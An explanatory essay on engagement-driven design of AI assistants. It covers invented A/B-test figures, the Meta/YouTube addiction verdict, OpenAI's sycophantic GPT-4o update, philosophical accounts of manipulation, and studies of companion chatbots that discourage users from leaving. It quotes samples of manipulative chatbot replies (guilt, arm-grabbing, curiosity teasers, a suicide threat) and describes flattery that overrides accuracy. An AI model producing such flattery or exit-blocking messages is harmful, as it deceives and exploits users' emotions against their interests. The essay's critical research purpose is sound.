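In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose it gives 100,000 people a plain assistant and another 100,000 a warmer one that greets them by name, remembers what they told it and asks how things went. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Users | Share of users | Minutes a day, plain | Minutes a day, warm | Effect of the extra time |
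|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set timers, check the weather | 75% | 4 | 4 | None |
| Practise a language | 20% | 20 | 23 | They learn more |
| Talk late at night | 5% | 40 | 60 | They sleep less and wish they had stopped |
| All users | 100% | 9.0 | 10.6 | |

The company's dashboard shows only the two averages in the bottom row. Use has risen by 1.6 minutes, or 18 per cent. If individual use has a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 minutes, so the gain can't plausibly be luck. The company releases the warm version.

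The late-night talkers, who are 5 per cent of users, produced 1.0 of the 1.6 extra minutes, and they are the ones the new version harmed. But the average would have been the same if their use had not changed and the language learners had talked for eight more minutes instead of three. A larger sample would only make the company more certain of that average. Nobody in the story intends to manipulate anyone. The designer wanted to help learners, and the manager approved a version that customers evidently preferred. If the company runs six such tests a year and each winning version increases use by 5 per cent, use grows by about a third over the year, and the assistant may end up with a manner that no one at the company would have proposed at the start.

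The same metric can also make a better product look worse, because an assistant that gets the answer right the first time shortens the conversation. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) acknowledges this: "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked."

A company could learn more than it learns by counting minutes if it asked people a week later whether they would rather have talked less, offered a daily limit to see who sets one, or looked separately at use after midnight. These measures are slower and noisier, so a team with a launch date has an obvious reason to skip them.

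### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a young user caused by the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She testified that she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

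American law largely protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters rather than on posts. They also showed the jury internal Meta documents. One, Michigan Public reports, included the argument that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, even though Instagram's minimum age is 13.

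According to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours across nine days and decided that both companies had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Schulze and Leib (2026) report in *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages* that the jurors also found the companies had failed to warn users of the dangers. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owes $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million. TikTok and Snapchat had settled before the trial.

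Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict and denied the companies a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube followed within a week, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The case was a test for about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending at the time of the verdict.

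The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's troubles, which did not require it to be the only cause. The defence pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. One jury's verdict about one childhood is weak evidence of how feeds affect the average user. But it is relevant to Zuckerberg's question, because the jury concluded that the product's design had harmed Kaley even though she kept using it for years.

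### Training on approval

A chatbot has no feed to scroll, but its developers can select for engagement when they train it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

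Like other developers, OpenAI adjusts its models towards replies that score well, but it combines several scores, which it calls reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

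An example, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. A candid reply scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If quality has a weight of 0.9 and approval 0.1, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who raises the weight on approval in small steps sees little wrong until it passes one third, when the model switches from the candid reply to the flattering one.

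OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, was patching the system prompt by Sunday night, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

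In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would probably help, since people tend to tire of flattery, but not with a user who is still delighted by it after a year.

Press reports add a commercial motive that OpenAI's account leaves out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. According to the investigation, a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because its users came back more often, and managers overrode a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone. OpenAI says only that users liked the model, though it lists "usage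 patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on whether OpenAI misread a signal about quality or correctly read one about growth. Outsiders can't settle that without the company's internal records.

The episode concerned typed chat. Someone talking to a smart speaker has no thumbs-up button to press, so developers of voice products may have to rely even more on how long people talk and whether they return.

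### How assistants earn money

A company's incentive to keep users engaged depends on how it gets paid. With a flat subscription, every extra conversation adds to the developer's computing costs and brings in no revenue, so the developer has no direct reason to want long sessions, but it does want people to keep paying. Like a gym, it profits most from members who feel attached but don't come too often. OpenAI presents subscriptions as a reason to trust it, arguing that people will subscribe long term if ChatGPT helps them. But they might also stay subscribed because cancelling would feel like leaving a friend, and OpenAI would earn the same income. Replika has sold attachment more directly by making a romantic relationship with its character a paid feature.

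Advertising ties income to use more closely. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) announced a test of ads for American adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. Labelled ads would appear below relevant answers, but not near topics such as mental health, and would not affect the answers. OpenAI says free users can opt out of the ads if they accept a lower daily allowance. According to the company's guide for advertisers, the system selects ads partly by "the context and intent of the current conversation", and advertisers can pay by view or by click. More conversation therefore gives OpenAI more places to put ads, and it can choose them with better information if users are more candid.

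OpenAI's advertising policy classifies grief, loneliness and relationship distress as "personal vulnerability", and OpenAI lists dating among the areas where it restricted or disallowed ads at launch. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to generate advertising revenue. OpenAI has promised not to do that, but keeping the promise costs it money and will cost more as its advertising business grows.

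Purchases create a different incentive. A firm that earns a commission when an assistant books a hotel benefits far more from a customer who accepts the first suggestion than from a long chat. Amazon sold Echo speakers cheaply in the hope that people would shop by voice through Alexa, but they mostly set timers and played music. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. People used Alexa constantly, so engagement evidently doesn't guarantee income. Companies may try again to profit from shopping through assistants, now that agents such as Muse and Dots can complete purchases on their own.

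### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all said publicly that they don't want to hold people's attention for its own sake. OpenAI makes this commitment in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's intention to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI also writes in its advertising principles, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Yet the company says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful. Frequent return may not always show this, since the late-night talkers in the invented test also return every day.

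The word "non-beneficial" also leaves OpenAI to judge what counts as beneficial. In October 2025 the company added a section to the Model Spec instructing its models to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. It has also introduced pop-up reminders to take a break during long sessions.

Anthropic's position mainly concerns how its model should behave. Its constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, says that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it and also help them find support elsewhere. This standard is more demanding than a time limit and harder to apply,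 because the model has to estimate what a stranger would endorse. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising, partly because ads would create an incentive to maximise time spent and return visits.

When Microsoft updated its Copilot assistant in October 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, wrote that the company was not chasing engagement or optimising for screen time. The same update gave Copilot's voice mode an animated face called Mico, which reacts to what the user says. This does not contradict Suleyman's statement, because an expressive face can make a short conversation pleasant. But Microsoft would need to look at how people's use changed to know whether the face also increases engagement.

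Outsiders can check some of this by holding test conversations with a model to see whether it flatters them or discourages them from seeing friends. OpenAI publishes test scenarios based on the Model Spec, and Anthropic has released a tool called Petri that runs such conversations automatically and scores them for sycophancy, among other things. Independent groups also run their own tests. In October 2026 the child safety organisation Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after it failed in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

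Developers also report their own results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance and said that an update had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. The company defined what counted as undesirable, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its later safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists mental health tests in which a simulated user talks to the model and tries to draw out bad replies. Such simulations are closer to real use than single questions, but they can't reproduce months of nightly conversation with the same person.

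These tests don't show which metrics decide a launch, how much user approval counts in training, or what the losing version in an A/B test was like. OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, so a model could follow it while another team used notifications to bring people back. The public learned of Meta's plans for "tweens" from documents disclosed in a court case, and of the version called HH from journalists who investigated. A company that wanted people to believe its promise about engagement could let an independent auditor see the dashboards it uses to judge a new voice or personality.

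## What makes an influence manipulative

In the invented A/B test, the company released the warmer assistant without meaning to harm the late-night talkers. Many people would call that manipulation, but the manager who approved the release could sincerely deny it. They might agree on all the facts and still disagree, because philosophers haven't settled what "manipulation" means. Four cases help show where the main accounts differ.

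- A nurse speaks slowly and kindly to a frightened patient, so that he will hold still for an injection he has agreed to.
- A car salesman pretends to like a customer, asks after her children and sells her a dearer model than she came for.
- A company tries several navigation voices on drivers and keeps the one whose directions they follow most readily.
- A company keeps an assistant that tells users "I missed you", because people who had that version talked for longer.

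### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Suppose a company wants a customer to renew a subscription. It could show her how often she used the service last year, which is rational persuasion because it offers her reasons she can weigh for herself. It could threaten to delete the only copies of her family photographs, which is coercion because it leaves her no acceptable alternative. It could tell her falsely that the price will double tomorrow, which is deception because it deliberately causes her to believe something false. The company could also put a weeping cartoon dog on the cancellation page. This neither deceives nor forces her, but most people would call it manipulative.

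Nudges are harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word for subtle, non-coercive influences meant to help people choose better. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level is nudging, and so is a surgeon who tells patients that 90 per cent survive an operation instead of saying that 10 per cent die. Few people object to a nudge that only makes information clearer. Other nudges work through habits of mind that people don't consciously control, and philosophers disagree about which of these nudges are manipulative.

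A voice assistant must have some tone of voice, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever one best overcomes the customer's judgement. A maker could argue that because some tone is unavoidable, nobody should object to a pleasant one. Defenders of nudges make a similar point about cafeterias, where some food has to go at eye level. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) answers this argument with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers inevitably bump into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

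### Five accounts and their counterexamples

An old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without engaging their ability to deliberate. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked as well as people imagine. This account leaves out guilt trips, which seem manipulative even though they give their targets plenty to deliberate about. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would include too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo has a subtler account, in which the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond properly to her own reasons. This fits guilt trips better, but it leaves open whether the reasons that count are the ones she recognises, the ones that serve her interests or the moral ones.

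Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They consider an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies to the hidden-influence account with a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice plans a trip to New York, and her father spends a weekend trying to make her feel guilty by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels. Defenders of the account can answer that Janice was able to weigh her father's tactic like any other consideration, so she gave in to a bad reason and was not manipulated. Klenk's second objection doesn't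 depend on intuitions about Janice. If a customer happens to see through a salesman, the account implies that he did not manipulate her, although he behaved exactly as he would have with a more trusting customer. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to teach the public to be alert than to restrain firms.

Whether manipulation has to be hidden matters for voice assistants because most users know that a company designed the voice. If it does, a company could end the manipulation by explaining its methods. Otherwise, a user might read and believe the explanation, still find it hard to end a conversation, and still be manipulated.

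Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept. On Noggle's definition, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks govern them. Beliefs should be true, for instance, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous without cause. Because the standard is the manipulator's own, someone who sincerely believes a harmless food additive is dangerous isn't manipulating people by frightening them about it. Some philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard, under which this would be manipulation.

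The usual counterexamples to the view that manipulation requires trickery involve pressure. In Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." She may have no false beliefs, and her alarm is appropriate. Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. That example is weaker, because voters persuaded by good arguments may have reason to complain only about the politician's character.

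Some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that is stronger than persuasion but falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who is not convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Shakespeare's Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello and ruins him without pressuring him to do anything. Most people who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

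Trickery and pressure can both be called manipulation, and Noggle suggests in a 2025 book that this is because both get people to make mistakes. Trickery gives a person a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure gets her to act against her own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop the nagging. Pressure may not always work this way, since a parent could sensibly judge that buying the phone is better than enduring more nagging. Shlomo Cohen, who debated Noggle in a 2026 special issue of the Journal of Practical Ethics, thinks that no strict definition will succeed. He holds that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a person like a machine.

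Klenk himself argues that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so. It doesn't matter whether such reasons exist. The salesman may honestly believe that the more expensive car suits his customer, but he would have feigned friendship even if he didn't. A method can also reveal a reason without an argument, as when a frightened voice alerts someone to danger.

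The main objection to this account is that it covers too much. Most advertising is careless in this sense, and so is a parent hurrying a toddler into his shoes. Klenk accepts that such cases count as manipulation and treats the term as morally neutral. That is consistent, but calling an assistant manipulative would then no longer be a criticism of it.

### The four cases compared

The table applies each account to the four cases. The bypassing column uses the strict version, in which the influence works without engaging deliberation.

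| Case | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's kind tone | Yes | No | No | No | No, if she wants him to grasp that he is safe |
| Salesman's false friendship | No | Yes | Yes | A little, if refusing feels rude | Yes |
| Navigation voice | Yes | Yes, unless drivers can easily learn how the company chose it | Only if the company wants more trust than the directions deserve | No | Yes, if the company cared only that drivers obeyed |
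| Assistant's affection | Partly | Yes, for most users | Not without an intention to mislead | Only if leaving feels unkind | Yes |

The strict bypassing account wrongly counts the nurse as manipulative and the salesman as not. The nurse's gentle tone calms the patient without any reasoning on his part, whereas the customer may think hard about the car while mistakenly trusting the salesman as a friend. The trickery account handles both cases better. The patient's fear was greater than the danger, so the nurse brought his feelings closer to the facts, while the salesman moved his customer's beliefs away from them.

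The navigation voice is harder to judge. Osika (2025), in *Anthropomorphic Design*, cites a 2009 experiment in which people trusted an automated product adviser more when it had a body and a voice than when it used plain text. A voice is not evidence that the advice is good. But if the directions are reliable, a trustworthy-sounding voice may only help nervous drivers rely on them as much as they should. The voice is harder to defend if it sounds equally sure about a motorway and a lane that may be flooded, and the company knows this. A company that wanted justified trust could make the voice sound doubtful when the route is doubtful, even if fewer drivers then followed it.

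The accounts disagree most about the affectionate assistant. Only carelessness gives a plain yes, and even that requires somebody, or something, with an aim.

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A salesman who asks about a customer's children knows why he is asking, but the software that compares two versions of an assistant has no purpose of its own in the same sense.

One response is to look for the intention in the company. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get others to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it. They needn't be aware of the aim. In Kate Manne's example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, seemingly to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend that. By Baron's standard, a company could manipulate its users if it set out to increase use and never asked how the warmer version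 had increased it.

This response is useful in practice because it identifies someone to hold responsible. It works less well the first time a company gets a surprising result, when nobody had reason to suspect that affection would keep people awake. It is also hard to apply to a large firm, where the manager may have a target to meet, the designer may have only good intentions, and a researcher elsewhere may have the worrying data.

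Another response treats selection by a metric as a substitute for intention. Some orchids look and smell like female bees, and male bees that try to mate with them carry away pollen. No orchid intends to fool a bee, but the flowers have this form because it fooled earlier bees. Similarly, "I missed you" is in the product because people who heard it talked for longer. An outsider can therefore apply Klenk's account without knowing anyone's intentions, by asking whether the company's test would have kept the affectionate version even if that version had revealed no reasons to users. It would have, because the test measured only how long people talked. The answer might be different if the company had kept whichever version users were more pleased with a week later.

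Selection can show what a feature is for, but a critic still needs to explain what is wrong with the way it works, since good writing increases use too. Tests also compare whole versions of a product, so the greeting by name may have caused all of the increase in use and "I missed you" none of it.

The remaining response is to drop the requirement of intention. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani take roughly this approach to deception in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*. They argue that design which presents a machine as humanlike, or as having aims or a self, exploits people's tendency to anthropomorphise, whether or not the designer meant it to. A regulator who adopted this approach wouldn't have to prove what anyone at a company intended.

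But accidents would then count too. Suppose a company picks a navigation voice at random, and it happens to sound like one driver's late mother, so she follows it without thinking. The voice has affected her judgement, but it would be odd to say that anyone had manipulated her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two chapters in the 2022 collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* take a middle position. Jessica Pepp and colleagues hold that machines manipulate in a looser sense of the word, and Sven Nyholm calls the influence of machines "manipulation-like". Both suggestions are reasonable, but they don't settle who is to blame.

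In 2021, Klenk raised a more radical possibility: if machines can't grasp what makes something a reason, they can't aim to reveal reasons, and so may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. Even a voice assistant's warning about ice on the road might then be manipulative, which is hard to accept. The premise is also less plausible now that language models routinely give and assess reasons. But a model that can do this may still not choose its words to reveal reasons, and whether it does depends partly on what its developer rewarded in training.

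For the affectionate assistant, the best answer probably combines the first two responses. The affection is no accident because a metric selected for it, and the company is responsible because it chose the metric and could have checked which behaviour it selected for. The company is even more clearly responsible if it writes "keep the user talking" into a system prompt. No employee may have written the guilt trip that the model then produces, but it serves an aim the company supplied.

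### Why manipulation is wrong

Manipulation often hurts people. The salesman's customer may have overpaid, and the late-night talkers lose sleep. Harm makes manipulation worse, but it can't be the only objection, because people also resent manipulation that has done them good. People still argue about nudges, for example, even when the nudges are beneficial.

Susser and colleagues hold that the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to make her own decisions. Osika has the same worry about humanlike products, because people respond to them automatically. Sarah Buss, a philosopher, doubts that autonomy explains much here, because manipulators usually leave the choice to their target and count on her to make it. Buss adds that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation, since falling in love tends to involve a lot of it. A defender of the autonomy objection can reply that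 false information or pressure makes a person less able to reach her own goals, even though the choice is hers.

A harder case is one in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend has supported her own decision and may well have done the right thing. Still, an honest method would have been better, which suggests that something was wrong with the manipulation even though it protected her autonomy overall. Or perhaps the friend undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long term.

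Critics who appeal to autonomy also need to be careful about whose choices they call manipulated. Sarah Skwire argued that two economists saw manipulation wherever poorer people spent money in ways the economists thought foolish. Somebody who would rather talk to an assistant until midnight than watch television may be making a good choice. To call that choice manipulated, a critic has to show what the company did to influence it, not just that the person stayed up late.

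A third objection is that manipulation is disrespectful, even when nobody loses anything. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", useful only if they move people. Renzo argues that a manipulator turns someone's capacity to decide into a tool for the manipulator's ends. He thinks this is true even when the end is the other person's happiness, because the manipulator has still imposed it. This explains why a user who enjoyed hearing "I missed you" might feel insulted to learn that the company chose those words without considering her reasons for talking.

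*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) makes a different argument, based on welfare. It holds that manipulation replaces the choices of people who probably know their own lives best with the choices of outsiders who know less. A usage dashboard gives an extreme version of the outsider's view, since it shows how long a user talked to the assistant but not that she has to be up at six.

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation has no special wrong of its own and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. This explains what was wrong in the salesman's case, since he deceived his customer. A critic of the affectionate assistant would have to name the right that it infringes, and the obvious candidate is a right not to be deceived or exploited. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ from one relationship to another. People expect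 some flattery from a salesman but would be hurt to discover it in a friend. If Greenspan is right, a company that sells its product as a friend accepts stricter terms than one that sells a satnav.

### Influence for the user's own good

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. Manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is hidden, for example, seems justified. Baron holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, but that some settings cancel it entirely, as when a play works on the audience's emotions or a footballer feints. Where nothing cancels the presumption, manipulation is wrong to some degree, but a greater good can outweigh the wrong. Even then, the manipulator should use an honest method if one is available, whereas someone in a setting that cancels the presumption has nothing to regret. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically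 bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease.

Babel and colleagues discuss an exercise coach that tells its user, "I believe in you! Keep going!" They sort humanlike design into four levels, from machines that claim no human traits to those that claim feelings and a self. The coach's phrase belongs at the second-highest level because it implies an agent with aims of its own but does not claim an inner life. They would allow this only for a strong reason, such as healthier habits, and acknowledge that the example is disputed.

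Whether an influence is manipulative depends largely on what the user asked for. If a runner picks a coach that shouts encouragement, she knows what the shouting is for, and the presumption is probably cancelled, as it is at the theatre. If the coach instead says, "I'll be so disappointed if you stop now," it is putting pressure on her that she didn't ask for. The benefit to her health might outweigh that pressure, but only if a sentence such as "You ran this far on Tuesday," which gives her a reason to think she can finish, wouldn't have worked about as well.

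Suppose a running app sends a user most of its encouragement in the week before her subscription renews. The extra runs do her as much good as any others, but the company can't defend the timing by pointing to her health, because it chose the timing to sell renewals.

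## Chatbot messages that discourage users from leaving

A user who says goodbye to an AI companion has made clear that she wants to leave. If the reply keeps her talking, the company can't easily claim that it was only following her wishes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collects such replies from popular apps and tests some of them in experiments. These replies are the best-documented case of simulated feeling that increases engagement.

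Some people say goodbye to chatbots, but most just leave. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of those with two newer companion chatbots. The share passed half in very long conversations, which may be partly because the search covered whole conversations and longer ones offer more chances of a match.

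### The audit

De Freitas and colleagues collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. Their abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", but the users were simulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. Two of the researchers categorized the replies and agreed closely.

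They judged 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps (37 per cent) to be manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing product from a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies and is not included in the 37 per cent.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
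|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Arousing curiosity, or fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
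| Restraining the user in words | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares total more than 100 per cent because some replies combined tactics. The experiments left out the last tactic. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, lists only the other five.

The ranking of the apps is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of Character.ai's characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will naturally object when people leave.

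### What the messages did

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives the averages. Its last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how much they would want to stop using it.

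| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds spent | Wish to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Curiosity | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Hurt or abandonment | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five manipulative messages increased activity by every measure. The paper's headline figure, a rise of "up to 14×", refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity message. The multiple is large because people wrote almost nothing after an ordinary farewell. After the curiosity message, they sent about three more messages and stayed about 82 seconds longer.

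Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the curiosity message. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five messages, but not how long they stayed, which suggests that they typed a quick retort and left. There was no evidence that guilt or enjoyment contributed. But participants gave these ratings after chatting, so the ratings can't establish that the feelings came before the extra messages.

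The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it. When Jessie claimed to fear being left alone again, one participant answered, "You have been more than enough." Another, whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less gentle ("I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol"). Politeness was more common than either curiosity or open annoyance, but the questionnaire had no question about it. It may explain much of the extra activity, and resembles the politeness that Reeves and Nass reported.

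Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the curiosity message with an ordinary farewell after five or 15 minutes of chat. The message worked equally well after chats of both lengths. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and did not change enjoyment. The three experiments had 3,458 participants in all, although according to the abstract there were four experiments and 3,300 people.

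The messages that sounded hurt or tried to restrain the user were the riskiest for the company, because people who read them were more inclined to quit, to warn others and to say that the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity message had none of these effects. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But when the researchers asked directly, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so perhaps they noticed it but didn't much mind.

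### From fifteen minutes to months

Participants in the main experiment said goodbye because the software told them to, not because they had decided to leave, and they had never talked to Jessie before the experiment. The people who said they would quit had never used the app. These are reasonable ways to isolate the effect of one message, but they are weak evidence of what happens over a year. Users might learn to ignore "one more thing" after hearing it ten times, as they learn to ignore pop-ups.

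Guilt could also grow over time. De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt in a single short chat, because people mostly feel it towards those they are close to. Many users of these apps are close to their companions. De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

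*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Hiniker, 2026) reports a diary and interview study of 16 young adults in relationships with AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. With only 16 participants, the study can't show how common such messages are or whether they made anyone stay. A company could test whether they do by giving some users ordinary farewells for six months, then comparing how many in each group quit and how many wished they had talked less.

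### General assistants and voice

Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) compiled a broader list of tactics for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* describes 37 patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging use, creating false emotional connection, and pushing people to pay. They started from existing lists of dark patterns in websites, games and other technology and worked out how each might appear in a chatbot. The list describes what to look for but doesn't measure how often the patterns occur, and they had not yet seen some of them in use. They also misquote the audit slightly, writing that 21 per cent of responses implied neglect. That was the share among manipulative replies only; about 8 per cent of all replies from the five apps implied neglect.

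Some examples come from the buttons around a conversation. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that an app called Cute AI asks departing users not to go and lets them choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". This is confirmshaming that presents leaving as cruelty to a character. Even ChatGPT's reminder to take a break has a large black button marked "keep chatting", while the option to leave is small plain text that reads "This was helpful".

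General assistants seem to rely less on guilt. *DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, left out confirmshaming on the grounds that chatbots rarely do anything like it. That judgement was made before any testing, and it is clearly wrong for companion apps. Joshi and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude often end an answer with a question or a suggested next step, and that ChatGPT had begun to add teasers that play on curiosity, such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Luria told 404 Media that these follow-ups have replaced infinite scroll. Many are useful, since a person who asks for a recipe may well want the shopping list. A teaser is harder to defend, because the model could have put the information in the answer.

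Researchers who rely on complaints will probably miss teasers, because few people would report an assistant for holding back a fun fact. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how users perceive dark patterns, refined its categories against 482 incidents from public databases. Such databases are better at capturing incidents like a chatbot posing as a licensed therapist.

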